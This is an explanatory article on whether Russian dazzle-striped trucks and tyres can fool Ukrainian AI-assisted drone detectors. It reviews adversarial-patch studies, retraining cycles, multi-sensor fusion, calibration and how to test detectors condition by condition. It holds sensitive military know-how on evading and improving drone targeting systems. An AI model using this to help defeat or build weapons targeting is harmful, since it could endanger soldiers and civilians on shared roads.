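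Her remark supports the theory less than the headline implies. She was talking about models that can be retrained, whereas the theory is about missiles with stored pictures. She named no model and gave no test result. The US military may have good intelligence on why Russian crews laid out the tyres, but a model's trouble with the tyres would not show why they did it.

It is unknown whether the tyres ever saved an aircraft. Crews must take them off before each flight and put them back afterwards, and the rubber would feed a fire that even a small drone could start.

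### Striped trucks on the supply roads

Photographs of Russian military trucks with bold white stripes began to circulate in late May 2026. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified Ural and KAMAZ trucks in two patterns, one of mostly straight zebra stripes and one of leaf-like swirls. The paint extended over the wheels and tyres. He could not tell whether the colour under the white was the standard dark green or black.

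At the time, Ukraine was attacking Russian supply roads far behind the front under a programme it calls "Logistic Lockdown". Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian summary of an article in The Telegraph, says strikes in this zone quadrupled between February and May. The open-source group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May. Much of the damage came from the Hornet, a polystyrene attack drone made in the United States that costs $4,600 according to Vesti.bg and $6,000 according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL.

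The number of painted trucks is unknown, and the published evidence consists of several photographs. Newdick had pictures of both stripes and swirls by 1 June, only days after the first striped truck drew attention. That is too soon for the swirls to be a response to retrained Ukrainian models, so they may just be the work of another painter, though RFE/RL suggested they might be a new pattern replacing the stripes as Russia adapted.

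Most reports compare the trucks with the dazzle paint of the First World War, which the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised in 1917 for a different purpose, to make torpedoes harder to aim. A submarine officer could see the ship through his periscope, but he had to aim at where it would be when the torpedo arrived. A torpedo running at 18 m/s takes about 55 seconds to cover 1,000 m, during which a ship moving at 5 m/s travels about 280 m. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University explains in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) that officers judged speed and heading from cues such as the height of the mast and the angle of the bow. Dazzle paint made those cues harder to read.

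Naval dazzle paint was meant to spoil estimates of distance and movement. A drone diving on a truck can correct its course until impact, so it does not need to predict where the truck will be a minute later. According to Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express similarly argued on 30 May that target-recognition software does not depend on such estimates. This is a good argument against the naval comparison, but it leaves open whether a detector recognises a striped truck as a truck.

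### What has to be true for stripes to work

Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that patterns missing from a drone's training pictures "would certainly have an effect" on its detector. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin thinks the striped paint may work better than many people realise. Neither described a test. The paint can save a truck only if several things are true at once, and the evidence for them is uneven.

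For the paint to work against machine vision, a trained detector has to take part in the search. The Telegraph reports that the Hornet's software was trained on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment. RFE/RL describes an operator selecting an object that the AI may have flagged, and the drone then attacking by itself. If these reports are right, a detector can influence which trucks the operator notices. Newdick also presumes that the paint is meant for the search, not the final dive.

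A Russian blogger quoted by Modern Ghana says instead that the Hornet uses AI in the last phase of its flight. If the AI then only follows a patch of pixels that the operator has chosen, as the software on the Lupynis does, it does not matter whether the patch looks like a truck. High-contrast stripes could even make the patch easier to follow.

Any protection from dazzle paint depends mostly on the drone using a visible-light camera. Defense Express wrote that paint would not affect thermal cameras, and Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian institute Project Ploughshares, expects dazzle paint to offer very little protection against them. Paint can still affect a thermal picture in daytime, because dark paint absorbs more sunlight than white paint and the stripes on a sunlit truck can differ in temperature. That contrast fades after sunset, and a thermal camera can still pick up the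 engine and the truck's outline either way. Ukrainian drones use both visible-light and thermal cameras, but none of these accounts describes the Hornet's camera.

The camera also has to be close enough to show the stripes. In the earlier example of a full-HD camera with a 32-degree view, one pixel covers about 30 cm at 1 km. A 30 cm stripe is only one pixel wide at that distance, and light and dark mostly blend, so a striped truck looks much like a truck of one intermediate shade. At 100 m the same stripe is 10 pixels wide. Shrinking the frame to 640 pixels wide before detection cuts these stripe widths to a third. The pattern therefore matters mainly within a few hundred metres or through a zoom lens.

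For the stripes to work, the detector's training images have to lack striped trucks, which was almost certainly the case in May 2026. In July, Humphreys still called zebra-striped trucks unlikely to appear in training data (*Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine*, UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026), but Ukrainian drones could have been filming them for weeks by then. The Ukrainian developers have not said whether they have added any.

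To hide a truck from a detector, paint has to push the detector's score below the confidence threshold. No public measurement shows this for any painted truck. De Cubber's "effect" could be a drop from 0.9 to 0.5, which would still leave the truck detected at the common threshold of 0.25. The TNO experiment hints that paint may have less effect than foliage, because the detector lost only about a third as many points with covers that, like paint, left most of a vehicle's outline intact. But that experiment tested how well the detector told vehicle types apart, mostly in close-ups taken from the ground.

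Finally, the operator may not notice a striped truck that the detector misses. A spokesman for Brave1 told RFE/RL that a person always authorises a strike, and The Telegraph's article treats the involvement of operators as a reason to doubt the paint. But an operator who only approves or rejects the detector's alerts can remove false alarms and never sees a truck that the detector missed. The operator helps against stripes only by also watching the video.

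Suppose the operator does watch it, and that stripes make a truck easier for a person to spot. With invented numbers, and assuming that the detector and the person err independently, the result is this:

| | Found by the detector | Spotted by the person | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truck | 70% | 40% | 82% |
| Striped truck | 30% | 60% | 72% |

The stripes lowered the detector's score by 40 points, but they lowered the combined score of the detector and the person watching by only 10. If that person had to watch four drones at once and looked only at the alerts, the combined score would fall by the full 40 points. Newdick says the paint is useful only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the truck with their own eyes, because it is far more conspicuous than the standard colour. The paint could therefore become more useful as Ukraine gives each operator more drones.

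No one has published a measurement of the paint's effect on the battlefield. One of the Russian bloggers who reported on the trucks thought the paint was unlikely to affect modern algorithms and said only combat would show whether it works. Measuring the effect would require knowing how many trucks are striped, as well as how many striped trucks are destroyed. If a tenth of the trucks that drones destroy are striped, the paint has helped if a fifth of all trucks on the road are striped, and has harmed if only a twentieth are. The measurement would also have to account for where the striped trucks drive, since units may paint the trucks that use the most dangerous roads.

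### Repainting against retraining

Humphreys expects any particular paint job to work only briefly. He said the Ukrainians would need to retrain their classifier on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, and the Russians could then change the paint and start the cycle again. Moore described the same problem with the tyres, saying that if it takes six months to teach a model about them, the adversary can put something else on the wings the next day. She wanted users to be able to label new pictures themselves and have the model retrained.

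If Russia changes its pattern every T weeks and Ukraine needs R weeks to field a model that recognises the new one, each pattern works for a share R / T of the time, or all of it if R is longer than T. With a new pattern every 12 weeks and three weeks of retraining, the paint protects trucks for a quarter of the time. If retraining takes Moore's six months, the paint protects them all the time.

Retraining begins only once somebody notices the problem. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and distributing a software update takes hours, but they call the time needed to notice an attack highly variable, because a missed target leaves no alert to examine. Stripes are easy to notice, and the striped trucks appeared widely on social media within days, so Ukrainian engineers did not have to discover them through their own missed detections.

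Retraining may also need less material than Humphreys suggests. Engineers can add stripes to pictures of plain trucks they already have. The TNO team did this with nets and branches, and recovered 13 of the 30 points its detector had lost. In a RAND study of radar images, Zhang and colleagues simulated small metal reflectors on top of vehicles, and their detector's mAP fell from 57 to 32. After retraining on images with reflectors, it rose to 56. However, the test used the same kind of reflectors as the training, whereas a Russian painter would try to use patterns the detector had not been trained on.

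Updating the drones also takes less work than repainting the trucks, because a new model can be sent to every drone as a file, while a new pattern has to be painted on each truck by hand. If painting takes two people three hours, a fleet of 2,000 trucks needs 12,000 person-hours for each change. During the changeover, some trucks still have the old pattern, which the detector already recognizes. Marijan nevertheless calls the paint quick and cheap, and thinks part of its purpose is to force the other side to adapt and spend resources.

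A model trained on many patterns may learn to rely less on the surface and more on the outline, and each new pattern would then be less effective against it. Newdick thinks it is unclear how hard it would be to deal with an endless supply of new patterns. A pattern that breaks up the outline in a new way might still work, and only a test on patterns the model had not trained on would show how well it had generalised.

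Newdick also points out that engineers could train a drone to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them and any striped truck would be presumed hostile. This is dangerous because civilian and military vehicles share these roads. Marijan warns that a system trained too heavily on one pattern may flag things that resemble it, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Carmakers in Britain also often disguise their test cars in a similar way.

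Even a low false-alarm rate could make civilian vehicles a large share of the alerts. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road in a day, and 20 are striped military trucks while the rest are civilian. A detector that looks for stripes, finds 18 of the trucks and flags 1% of the civilian vehicles would raise about 10 false alarms, so more than a third of its alerts would be for civilians. The person who approves each strike is then essential, and has to look at the vehicle under the pattern. De Cubber similarly argues for keeping target classes narrow, because nobody would want a model trained on military buses to detect school buses as well.

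### Patterns computed against a model

Adversarial patterns work far better when added digitally to an image than when applied to a real vehicle. In a small experiment with pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, Zhang and colleagues cut a classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8% when they knew everything about it. When they knew neither its design nor its training pictures, accuracy still fell to 18%. But they altered every pixel digitally, which an army cannot do to the view from an enemy's drone. A printed pattern covers only part of the scene, and printing, weather, distance and the camera can all weaken its effect.

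In a test published in 2022, a RAND team attached printed patches to a Jeep and drove it through brush and high desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 ft (120 m). The team had computed the patches with full knowledge of the three detectors, which is the best case for an attacker. When the team added the patches to images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. On the real Jeep, the patches disturbed the detectors only at low altitude, for instance by making them report the vehicle as two separate objects. Above about 100 ft (30 m), the camera no longer resolved the patterns clearly and the effect disappeared.

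The pixel counts make this plausible. The table gives the length in pixels, before any resizing, of three things seen by a full-HD camera with the 32-degree view.

| | At 30 m | At 100 m | At 300 m | At 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe 30 cm wide | 33 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Roof patch 1.19 m long | 133 | 40 | 13 | 4 |
| Truck 7 m long | 781 | 234 | 78 | 23 |

At 1 km, a patch covering much of a car's roof is about four by three pixels, too few to show a detailed pattern, while the truck is still 23 pixels long.

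More recent tests also found the gap, but its size varied. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, computed patterns against a YOLOv3 detector they had trained on overhead pictures of cars. They placed either a printed sheet of 1.19 by 0.84 m on a car's roof or strips 3.2 m long and 20 cm wide around the car. In digital tests, the strips worked best and cut the detector's average score by up to 85.5%. Outdoors, the roof sheet did better because it was visible more consistently. Simulating bad weather while computing the patterns did not reliably help.

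Woo and Lee report the roof sheet's physical effect as an "objectness score ratio" of 0.197 to 0.343. If this is the score with the sheet divided by the score without it, as the name suggests, a car that normally scores 0.9 would score between 0.18 and 0.31. At a threshold of 0.25, the detector would miss the car at the low end of that range and detect it at the high end, so a large drop in score does not always cause a missed detection. The team had full access to the detector, an old model first published in 2018.

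Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) were more sceptical in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They used only colours that their printer could reproduce and limited the decal to 2 m across, to fit a flat surface on a vehicle seen from almost directly above. In their simulated pictures, each pixel covered 5.6 cm on the ground, as it would for the example camera at about 190 m. The decal was therefore about 36 pixels across, and the camera would average away any detail smaller than a pixel.

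The study compared each pattern with a control patch of the same size. Much of the apparent success against detectors came from having any object on the vehicle, whatever its pattern. The computed pattern raised the success rate against each of the four detectors by at most 2.6 percentage points over the control. It did better against some models that label an image pixel by pixel, with a gain of 12 points in one case. The control patch's effect suggests that crude alterations such as tyres and stripes can also lower a detector's performance somewhat, without any computation.

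Shrestha and colleagues then photographed printed decals and found no measurable effect. Their test could only rule out success rates above 13.3%, and the simulation had predicted 12.1%, so it was too small to show whether the decals fail outdoors or work about as rarely as in the simulation. Earlier studies that they review had mixed results. Den Hollander and colleagues found that patches meant to hide vehicles from an aerial detector became less effective with distance, while Du and colleagues placed patches on and near real cars and reported that the attack still worked outside the simulation.

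Tests of patterns that cover a whole vehicle report higher success rates, but they usually use scale models. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) printed its camouflage on film for a 1:18 scale vehicle and reports physical success rates of 66%, 73% and 71% against three groups of vision models. The rates were lower than in the driving simulator CARLA, which the paper attributes to differences between the simulated and real scenes. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale models of an Audi. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) put an 18 cm 3D-printed car in front of projected photographs, and took too few pictures for a reliable AP50.

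Scale limits what these tests can show. A 1:18 model photographed from 1 m fills as much of the picture as a full-size vehicle at 18 m. To imitate a vehicle at 1 km, the photographer would have to stand about 55 m away. Photographing a model also leaves out haze, a drone's vibration and video compression. The 2025 study's wide range of viewing angles came from the simulator, where the camera looked from every side and from up to 60 degrees above the horizontal. That range covers a drone's view of a truck from the side but not from directly overhead, where the roof fills most of the view.

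Light is another problem, because a pattern's colours look different at dusk, under cloud or in harsh sun. Attackers can compute a pattern that works reasonably well across many conditions, but it tends to work less well in any one of them than a pattern made for that condition.

A printed pattern is a poor way to fool a thermal camera, since most inks and paints emit heat about equally well and differ mainly in how much sunlight they absorb. A thermal pattern has to consist of differences in temperature or emissivity, and a thermal image has fewer pixels to show it. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) presents an attack on detectors that combine visible and infrared images, and cites an earlier patch meant to work against both in the physical world. Such an attack would have to stay effective as the visible and infrared images of a vehicle change in different ways over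 the day.

### RAND's assessment and the drones over Ukraine

Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. An attacker needs to know a good deal about the model, cannot choose the angle or distance from which the enemy films, and often has cheaper and more effective ways to hide. They estimated that a pattern might have to be as large as a football field to work against surveillance from very far away, which is too large for a truck.

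Zhang and colleagues also calculated that even if a pattern fooled the detector in 99% of frames, at 30 frames a second the detector would find the vehicle on average once every 3.3 seconds, enough for tracking software to follow it. At five frames a second, the average gap would be 20 seconds. The calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, as they acknowledge. In practice a pattern that works in one frame probably works in the next, as a camouflage net does, so the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

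Part of RAND's assessment applies poorly to Ukraine. It imagined the United States searching for one valuable object with cameras, radar and radio interception, with some of the sensors up to 250 km away. Ukrainian drones fly much closer, and an attack drone's camera can capture every detail of a pattern during the final approach. But by then the drone has usually found its target, so the pattern would have to defeat the tracking software rather than the detector.

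Attackers may also find it easier to learn about the model than in RAND's scenario. Ukrainian engineers build on open-source vision software, according to CSIS, and Russian engineers might be able to recover a model from a drone that crashes behind Russian lines, depending on how well its makers protected the model. Even then, they would face the printing, distance and lighting problems that weakened the patterns in RAND's and Shrestha's tests, and Ukraine could replace the model. RAND acknowledged that such attacks could become a significant risk. It advised the US military to replicate published attacks, though its own researchers had been unable to reproduce some of them and suspected that the published results were hand-picked.

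## Retraining, combined sensors and testing condition by condition

Replacing a model that the enemy has learned to evade helps only if the new one does better where the old one failed, and an average score doesn't show that. A robust detector has a known and acceptable loss in performance under each named condition, such as fog, darkness or netting. For example, a hypothetical detector might find 80% of trucks in clear daylight, 65% in light fog and 15% under nets. A unit that knows these rates can use the detector in light fog and find another way to check woods where trucks may be under nets. If it knows only the average, it may take a lack of detections to mean that the woods are empty.

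How much loss is acceptable depends on the job. Liezenga and colleagues say that what counts as "reasonable performance" in a military setting is an open question and varies with context. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lists two common uses for models trained on the Avengers data. In the first, the model guides the drone on its final approach to a target that an operator has picked, so recall hardly matters. In the second, the drone enters an assigned area, detects a target itself and acts according to its mission logic. Low recall then wastes a flight, and a false alarm may send the drone at a civilian car unless a person still has a link to check its choice.

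Engineers can reduce the losses by retraining on fresh footage or by gathering more evidence about each target. Testing shows whether they succeeded.

### Footage and labels

Ukraine has far more footage than it can label. By December 2024 the nonprofit system OCHI had collected 2 million hours of video from more than 15,000 drone crews, according to The Japan Times (2024). The defence ministry's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly* reports a 2025 statement by deputy defence minister Yurii Myronenko that fixed-wing drones along the front were producing over 50,000 video streams a month. The ministry's 2026 figure of more than 100,000 covers drones in general, so part of the increase may come from counting more kinds of drone.

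Detectors learn from labelled images, though. At 30 frames a second, OCHI's 2 million hours contain about 216 billion frames, while the ministry's labelled collection has 5 million. At 30 seconds each, labelling those 5 million would have taken about 42,000 hours, or a year's work for about 20 people. "Walrus", who develops drones for Ukraine's National Guard, says in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that the challenge is getting enough properly labelled and cleaned data. In his experience, label quality matters far more than model quality.

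Most of the ministry's labelled frames come from DELTA, the army's digital command system, which includes the VEZHA streams. Myronenko said that thousands of videos are added every day and that a dedicated team labels them. According to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, outside developers submit their training and validation code to a secure platform where training takes place, so they do not handle the footage themselves. CSIS adds that a drone maker can request footage that matches its product's altitude, camera and resolution.

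Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Ukrainian training sets often cover only one sector of the front and one type of drone. The training data then closely matches the conditions of use until the unit moves or the leaves fall. Narrow models therefore probably need retraining more often than broad ones.

Ukraine opened Brave1 Dataroom in January 2026. Developers can train and test models there on visual and thermal images of aerial targets, such as Russia's Shahed attack drones, using software from the American company Palantir. So far it does little for finding vehicles on the ground, but Military Times' *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (2026) quotes a plan to add other areas later. More than 100 companies had joined by June, according to ArmyInform's *Over 100 Ukrainian defence-tech firms use Brave1 Dataroom to train AI* (2026).

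Avengers Labs, the collection the ministry opened to Ukrainian companies in August 2026, includes footage of ground vehicles. Later that month, Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* describes the first two projects, neither of which is a detector for drone video. One turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors, and the other is on low-power chips for drones.

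### How much of the footage shows difficult conditions

None of the public descriptions gives the share of footage that shows night, bad weather, camouflage or decoys. The ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* says the Dataroom's collections cover different weather, times of day and sensors. The British government says Avengers' data come from daylight cameras and infrared sensors.

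The largest collection on offer outside Ukraine has the same gap. In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia, announced a collection of more than half a million hours of Ukrainian drone footage for approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, says in DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) that buyers get "every weather condition, every terrain type". That could be true even if the collection held only ten minutes of dense fog. Kant did not disclose where the footage came from, so buyers can't easily tell which drones or which parts of the front it represents.

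The company also says the footage is already labelled and validated. Taking one frame per second would produce 1.8 billion pictures, 360 times the ministry's collection, and labelling them by hand at 30 seconds each would take 15 million hours. So either software drew most of the labels, or far fewer than one frame per second is labelled. If a model draws the labels, the vehicles it misses stay unlabelled, and the next model is trained to treat them as background. People can correct this only in the frames they check, and they will find the best-hidden vehicles last.

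The way analysts watch live video may have a similar effect. CSIS reports that VEZHA gives low priority to feeds over relatively empty fields. This saves analysts' time, but a field with a well-hidden vehicle looks empty, so its footage probably gets less attention and fewer labels. Labellers could offset this by checking a random sample of quiet footage, along with frames where two models' detections differ.

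Even if the share of frames showing each condition were known, it could overstate how varied the footage is. If 1% of the 5 million frames showed dense fog and came from clips of 200 frames each, those 50,000 frames would show only 250 situations, perhaps from a few foggy weeks.

### How long an update takes

No public source reports how long it takes for units to receive an updated image model after a new Russian countermeasure appears. CSIS gives a figure only for Zvook, the network of microphones. When a new type of drone appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, and then updates all the stations remotely.

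Retraining a detector on images probably takes longer than retraining one on sound. One type of engine sounds much the same over Kharkiv as over Odesa, but a new kind of camouflage net looks different from each angle and distance and in each season. The Zvook team also has a sound to work from, whereas engineers can't collect examples of a hidden vehicle that nobody found. Before the first snowfall, they have only footage from earlier winters, which may show older vehicles and covers.

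The work of installing the new model depends on where it runs. A model on a server needs replacing once, but drones in storage keep the old one until someone updates them. CSIS says fitting ZIR System's module to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month. That covers the hardware and the first installation, so later updates should be quicker.

Retraining on fresh data helps most with unfamiliar paint, added armour and new surroundings. It also helps with covers that leave part of the target visible, and with decoys that look different from real targets on camera and are labelled correctly. It can't help a detector find a truck that fog hides completely.

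### What extra evidence can add

A system can also collect more evidence about the same target by using a second camera, combining many frames, or reporting low confidence so that a person or another drone looks again.

| Cause of error | Second camera | More frames | Reporting doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little signal | Helps if the second camera works in the dark or through haze | Averages out noise if some trace remains | Can mark a picture as too poor to search |
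| Cover | Helps if the cover blocks only one camera | Helps if the view changes or the target moves | Can mark a place as hidden from view |
| Imitation | Exposes decoys with the wrong heat | Exposes wrong movement, or none for weeks | Helps little, since a good decoy scores high |
| Unfamiliar look | Thermal pictures mostly ignore paint | Helps little while the target looks the same | Works sometimes, but models can be confidently wrong |

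### When a second camera helps and when it misleads

The gain from combining cameras can be modest. The three cameras that Wang and colleagues combined found 70% of the camouflaged targets, against 62% for the best one alone. Separately, the cameras missed 48%, 41% and 38%. If those errors had been independent, 1 − 0.48 × 0.41 × 0.38, or about 93%, of the targets would have been found by at least one camera. The combined network could not accept every report from every camera, because it also had to limit false alarms. Still, the gap suggests that the cameras often missed the same targets, which is plausible because a target that covers few pixels is hard for all three to detect.

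Software can merge the two cameras' pictures before detection, merge their features inside the network, or run a detector on each picture and combine the boxes. The first two methods need the pictures to line up. If the pictures are taken 50 milliseconds apart while the drone's camera swings at 10 degrees a second, the view shifts by half a degree. In the 640-pixel picture with a 32-degree view, that is 10 pixels, more than the length of the truck at 1 km. The warm spot and the truck's outline then lie side by side, and the network may detect them as two weak objects.

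Combining boxes avoids this problem but needs a rule for when to accept a detection. Suppose a daylight detector finds 60% of vehicles with two false alarms an hour, a thermal detector finds 50% with three, and their errors are independent. Accepting a detection from either one finds 80% of vehicles, with five false alarms an hour. Requiring both to agree removes nearly all the false alarms but finds only 30% of vehicles.

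A poor picture from one camera can also make the combined system miss an object that the other camera shows clearly. A network trained mostly on daytime footage may learn to rely on the daylight camera, whose picture usually has more detail, but at night that camera records mainly noise. If a warm truck scores 0.05 on the daylight detector and 0.9 on the thermal detector, and the system weights those scores by 0.8 and 0.2, the combined score is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22. At a threshold of 0.25 the system misses the truck, although the thermal detector alone would have found it. Networks that merge features have no such simple weights, but they can fail in the same way.

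Engineers can blank out one camera's picture at random during training so that the network learns to work with either camera alone. They can also adjust how much weight each camera gets according to the light level. This adjustment helps at night but not at thermal crossover, when the thermal picture is weak and the light may still be good.

Disagreement between cameras is also hard to interpret. A system that accepts only warm targets would reject real guns that have gone cold as well as unheated decoys.

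Testing combined cameras well requires images that both cameras recorded at the same time. Shuvo and colleagues list combining different kinds of image as future work, but they could not test it with their recoloured daylight photographs.

In Ukraine, combining sensors also means putting separate reports on one map. CSIS describes a shift towards merging drone video, satellite pictures, sound and text, and gives the example of drone operators who check places mentioned in chat messages and intercepted Russian calls. An intercepted call can reveal a truck hidden under a net that the drone's cameras can't see through.

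### Many frames of one target

Suppose a detector finds a truck in 40% of single frames and mistakes a patch of mud for a truck in 2%. The system raises an alert only if it gets at least three detections in the same place within 20 frames (four seconds at five frames a second). If the errors in successive frames were independent, the system would report the truck in 99.6% of cases and the mud in 0.7%.

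If the errors instead lasted through all 20 frames, the system would find 40% of trucks and report 2% of the mud patches, the same as with a single frame. Real footage falls between these two cases, closer to the first for sensor noise and to the second for a net or a good decoy.

The drone can make the frames less alike by flying around a wood, but that costs flying time and exposes it for longer.

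Van Lier and colleagues measured a large gain with three frames in bad weather, but their camera was fixed, so a moving drone would probably gain less.

### A detector that reports doubt

Engineers can convert a detector's confidence score into a probability, which is called calibration. They collect the detections that scored around 0.8 on footage the model has not trained on and count how many were real. If 60% were, the system can show the operator "60%" for that score. The calibration holds only for footage similar to that used for the count, so a score that corresponded to a 60% probability in June may correspond to 30% in November fog.

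Another method is to train several models separately and compare their outputs. If four of five detect a truck, that is stronger evidence than if only one does. Running five models takes about five times the computing power, which a server may have but a cheap chip on a small drone usually doesn't. Models trained on the same pictures also tend to make the same mistakes, so all five may classify the same inflatable tank as real.

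Both methods apply only to boxes the detector has drawn, so they give no measure of uncertainty for a vehicle it missed. For missed vehicles, it is more useful to know how well the detector could search the area. Software can estimate fog, blur and darkness from the frame and look up the recall that earlier tests found in similar pictures.

How much an empty result lowers the chance that a vehicle is present depends on the detector's recall in those conditions. Suppose there is a 30% chance before the flight that a vehicle is in a certain wood, and the detector reports nothing. If its recall there is 75%, the chance falls to 0.3 × 0.25 / (0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7), or about 10%. If fog and leaves have cut its recall to 20%, the chance is still about 26%, although the operator sees the same empty screen.

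### Testing one condition at a time

Looking up recall by condition requires tests that keep the conditions separate. The fourth set of pictures made by Shuvo and colleagues combines mild fog, motion blur and changes in contrast, so their detector's AP50 of 69.4 on it doesn't show how much each one affected detection. A unit that wants to know how many vehicles it will miss also needs the recall at the threshold it will use, because AP50 can be higher where recall is lower. On this set, the detector's AP50 was 9 points higher than on plain grey pictures, but its recall was about 12 points lower, at 55.5% against 67.1%.

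The clearest comparisons change only one condition. For example, a team can film the same trucks in the same field within the hour, first uncovered and then under nets, and attribute most of the difference in detection to the nets. In the STORE footage, the camera angle and the country changed together, and Liezenga and colleagues write that they would have preferred to film from both angles at both sites.

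The test footage must also come from places and days not in the training set. Even a separate test set can overstate performance if engineers keep using it to choose between models. Suppose the team tests ten models on 81 vehicles each, and every model has a true recall of 70%. If their results varied independently, the best of the ten would by chance appear about 8 points better than it is. The Avengers team would also need to update its test set as Russian covers change.

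### How many targets a test needs

A test on a few vehicles gives a rough answer. If the true recall is p, the number of independent targets needed to measure it within a margin E at 95% confidence is about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²

For a recall of 70% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.01, or 81. For a margin of 5 points it is 323, because halving the margin takes four times as many targets. A 95% confidence level means that about 95% of repeated tests on new targets would give a recall within the margin of the true value.

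These numbers apply to each condition. Day and night, four kinds of weather, three kinds of cover and two ranges of distance make 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 48 combinations, which would require 3,888 targets at 81 each. Testing a clear-day baseline and seven single changes, such as night, fog or nets, requires 648. But this leaves out combinations, and a net at dusk may reduce detection by more than the sum of their separate effects. A sensible test would add the few combinations that units meet most often.

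Many frames of one vehicle do not count as many targets, because each repeats most of what the last one showed. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent observations as

N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where N is the number of frames, m the number per vehicle, and r the correlation between frames of the same vehicle, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose a team films 20 trucks for 50 frames each and r is 0.8. The 1,000 frames are then worth about 25 independent ones. Someone who ignored this would give the recall a margin of 3 points, when the real margin is about 18.

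Vehicles filmed together share the weather, the drone and the angle, so ten trucks in one column also count as fewer than ten independent targets. Testers with ten trucks can still get useful numbers by moving each one to new places on different days, but if all ten are the same model, the results would show nothing about other models.

Comparing an old model with its replacement takes fewer targets if both process the same footage. Suppose the old model finds 50 of 81 vehicles and the new one finds 60. If each had been tested on a different set of 81 vehicles, the 12-point gap would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so it could be due to chance. On the same 81 vehicles, the new model might find 12 that the old one missed and miss two that the old one found. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 80 such tests.

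### Empty scenes, decoys and false alarms per hour

Most reconnaissance video shows empty ground, and a test with a vehicle in every clip cannot measure how the detector behaves there. The test set therefore needs hours of footage without vehicles, including footage of empty camouflage nets and freshly cut branches. Decoys and wrecks need their own test sets, with results reported separately.

False alarms per hour over empty ground is a better measure than precision because it doesn't depend on how many targets there are. Users can work out the precision for their own area. For example, if a detector has 70% recall and raises 0.5 false alarms an hour, and one vehicle comes into view each hour, 0.7 of every 1.2 reports are real, or 58%. If one vehicle comes into view every ten hours, 12% of reports are real.

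The evaluator has to count each false object once, not once per frame. At five frames a second, an hour of video has 18,000 frames, so false alarms in 0.1% of them could be 18 separate alerts or one rock that stayed in view for a few seconds.

Showing that false alarms are rare takes a lot of footage. If a detector raises none in H hours of video containing no targets, its false-alarm rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3 / H per hour. Showing a rate below one in ten hours therefore takes about 30 hours of such video without a false alarm for each condition tested.

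### What Ukraine's test sites publish

Ukraine has places to run such tests. At the defence ministry's Iron Range, manufacturers test new products with military experts. The range handled nearly 750 applications and more than 550 tests in its first year, according to UNITED24 Media, but those figures cover all kinds of equipment and don't measure detector performance. Companies can train, test and validate models in the Dataroom, but the ministry's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* and its later announcements contain no test results. Neither site appears to publish detection rates by condition.

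A developer known as "Jack", who works on drones for the National Guard, told Euromaidan Press that night thermal tracking differs from daylight tracking and that each scenario needs its own training and evaluation. At least some engineers in Ukraine therefore already consider conditions separately, and the ministry may keep results for each condition secret.

Myronenko also said in 2025 that the ministry was preparing a simpler procedure for manufacturers to test AI on the battlefield. Such tests include real Russian camouflage, weather and jammed links, and they can measure false alarms wherever someone checks the reports. They are much worse at measuring recall, because nobody knows how many vehicles the drone flew past, whereas on a range the testers know how many they parked.
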